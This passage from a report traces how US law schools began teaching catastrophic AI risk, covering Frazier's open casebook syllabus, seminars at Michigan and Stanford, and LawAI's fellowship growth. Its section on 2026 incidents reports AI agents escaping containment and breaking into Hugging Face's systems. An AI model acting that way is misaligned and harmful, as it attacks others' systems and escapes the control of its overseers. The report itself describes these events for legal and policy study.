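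Salib and Arbel's lunchtime talk can't have prompted the course, which was already on that term's timetable. An indirect link is possible, since Goldsmith co-founded Lawfare, which published the center's agenda, and he may well have read it. But neither teacher is known to have credited the center, and as senior professors with long records in technology and national security law, they probably didn't need a new network to introduce them to the subject.

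An open casebook on catastrophic AI risk has a closer connection to the center. Open Casebook's *A template syllabus* lists Kevin Frazier as the contact, and he almost certainly wrote its introduction. The casebook was meant to help other professors start their own courses, and the introduction also lists field-building goals: a group of scholars who teach the subject, more young professionals working on AI safety, and more scholarship. Professors can copy the material, cut it to fit their term and publish their own version.

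The full course lasts 16 weeks. A project counts for 60% of the grade. For it, students choose a risk, review the literature, write a memo to a particular official and then pitch their proposal in ten minutes. They also write short analyses of specific threats, explaining what makes each one more likely, who could change that, and what legal authority those people would have.

Frazier thanks the Legal Priorities Project, now LawAI, for encouraging the work. He doesn't mention the center, and his use of LawAI's old name suggests that he wrote the syllabus before the center launched or soon after. The syllabus therefore shows what one of the center's directors was trying to do, but it is not a product of the center. Frazier also planned a mailing list for professors teaching such courses, but it had not started when he wrote. The center's October 2025 list may have grown out of that plan, though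 no source connects them. There is no public count of how many law schools have used the casebook.

Other courses have different origins. *Michigan Law Mini-seminar Considers AI Doomerism and Technology Risk* (Weir, 2025) describes a small seminar led by Salomé Viljoen at Michigan, called Does AI Pose an Existential Threat to Humanity?, which opened with the alignment problem. Stanford Law School's seminar *AI & National Security*, taught by a deputy general counsel at OpenAI, includes preparing for catastrophic risks. Neither description mentions the center. A handful of courses at rich law schools is also weak evidence of what most American law students learn.

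### The incidents of 2026

Failures to contain AI agents gave law schools a further reason to take up the subject. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also disclosed serious failures. On 24 August, LawAI and a Washington think tank held a two-hour discussion of these failures, with a keynote by a member of Congress (LawAI, 2026). In September, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) urged international lawyers to act on the warnings from the heads of AI companies.

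Harvard returned to the subject that autumn, when Harvard Law Today's *Are you an AI idealist, alarmist, or skeptic?* (2026) announced a course on the values, incentives and anxieties behind AI. In November, scholars at the law school's Rappaport Forum discussed what the Hugging Face attack meant for government, according to Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026). A cyberattack by AI agents raises obvious legal questions, so a law school could have held this discussion without prompting from a field-building organisation.

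The incidents can't explain everything, since the Michigan seminar and Lessig and Goldsmith's course came before them. Interest was already rising fast. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 6,089 applications for its research fellowships in 2025, up from 638 in 2024. Some of that rise may reflect better advertising or more places, but it suggests that many students and young lawyers were looking for a way into the field. The center may have helped create that demand through its 2024 agenda, or it may have started at a good time. Determining which would take evidence from new scholars themselves, such as a survey asking what first drew them to AI risk.
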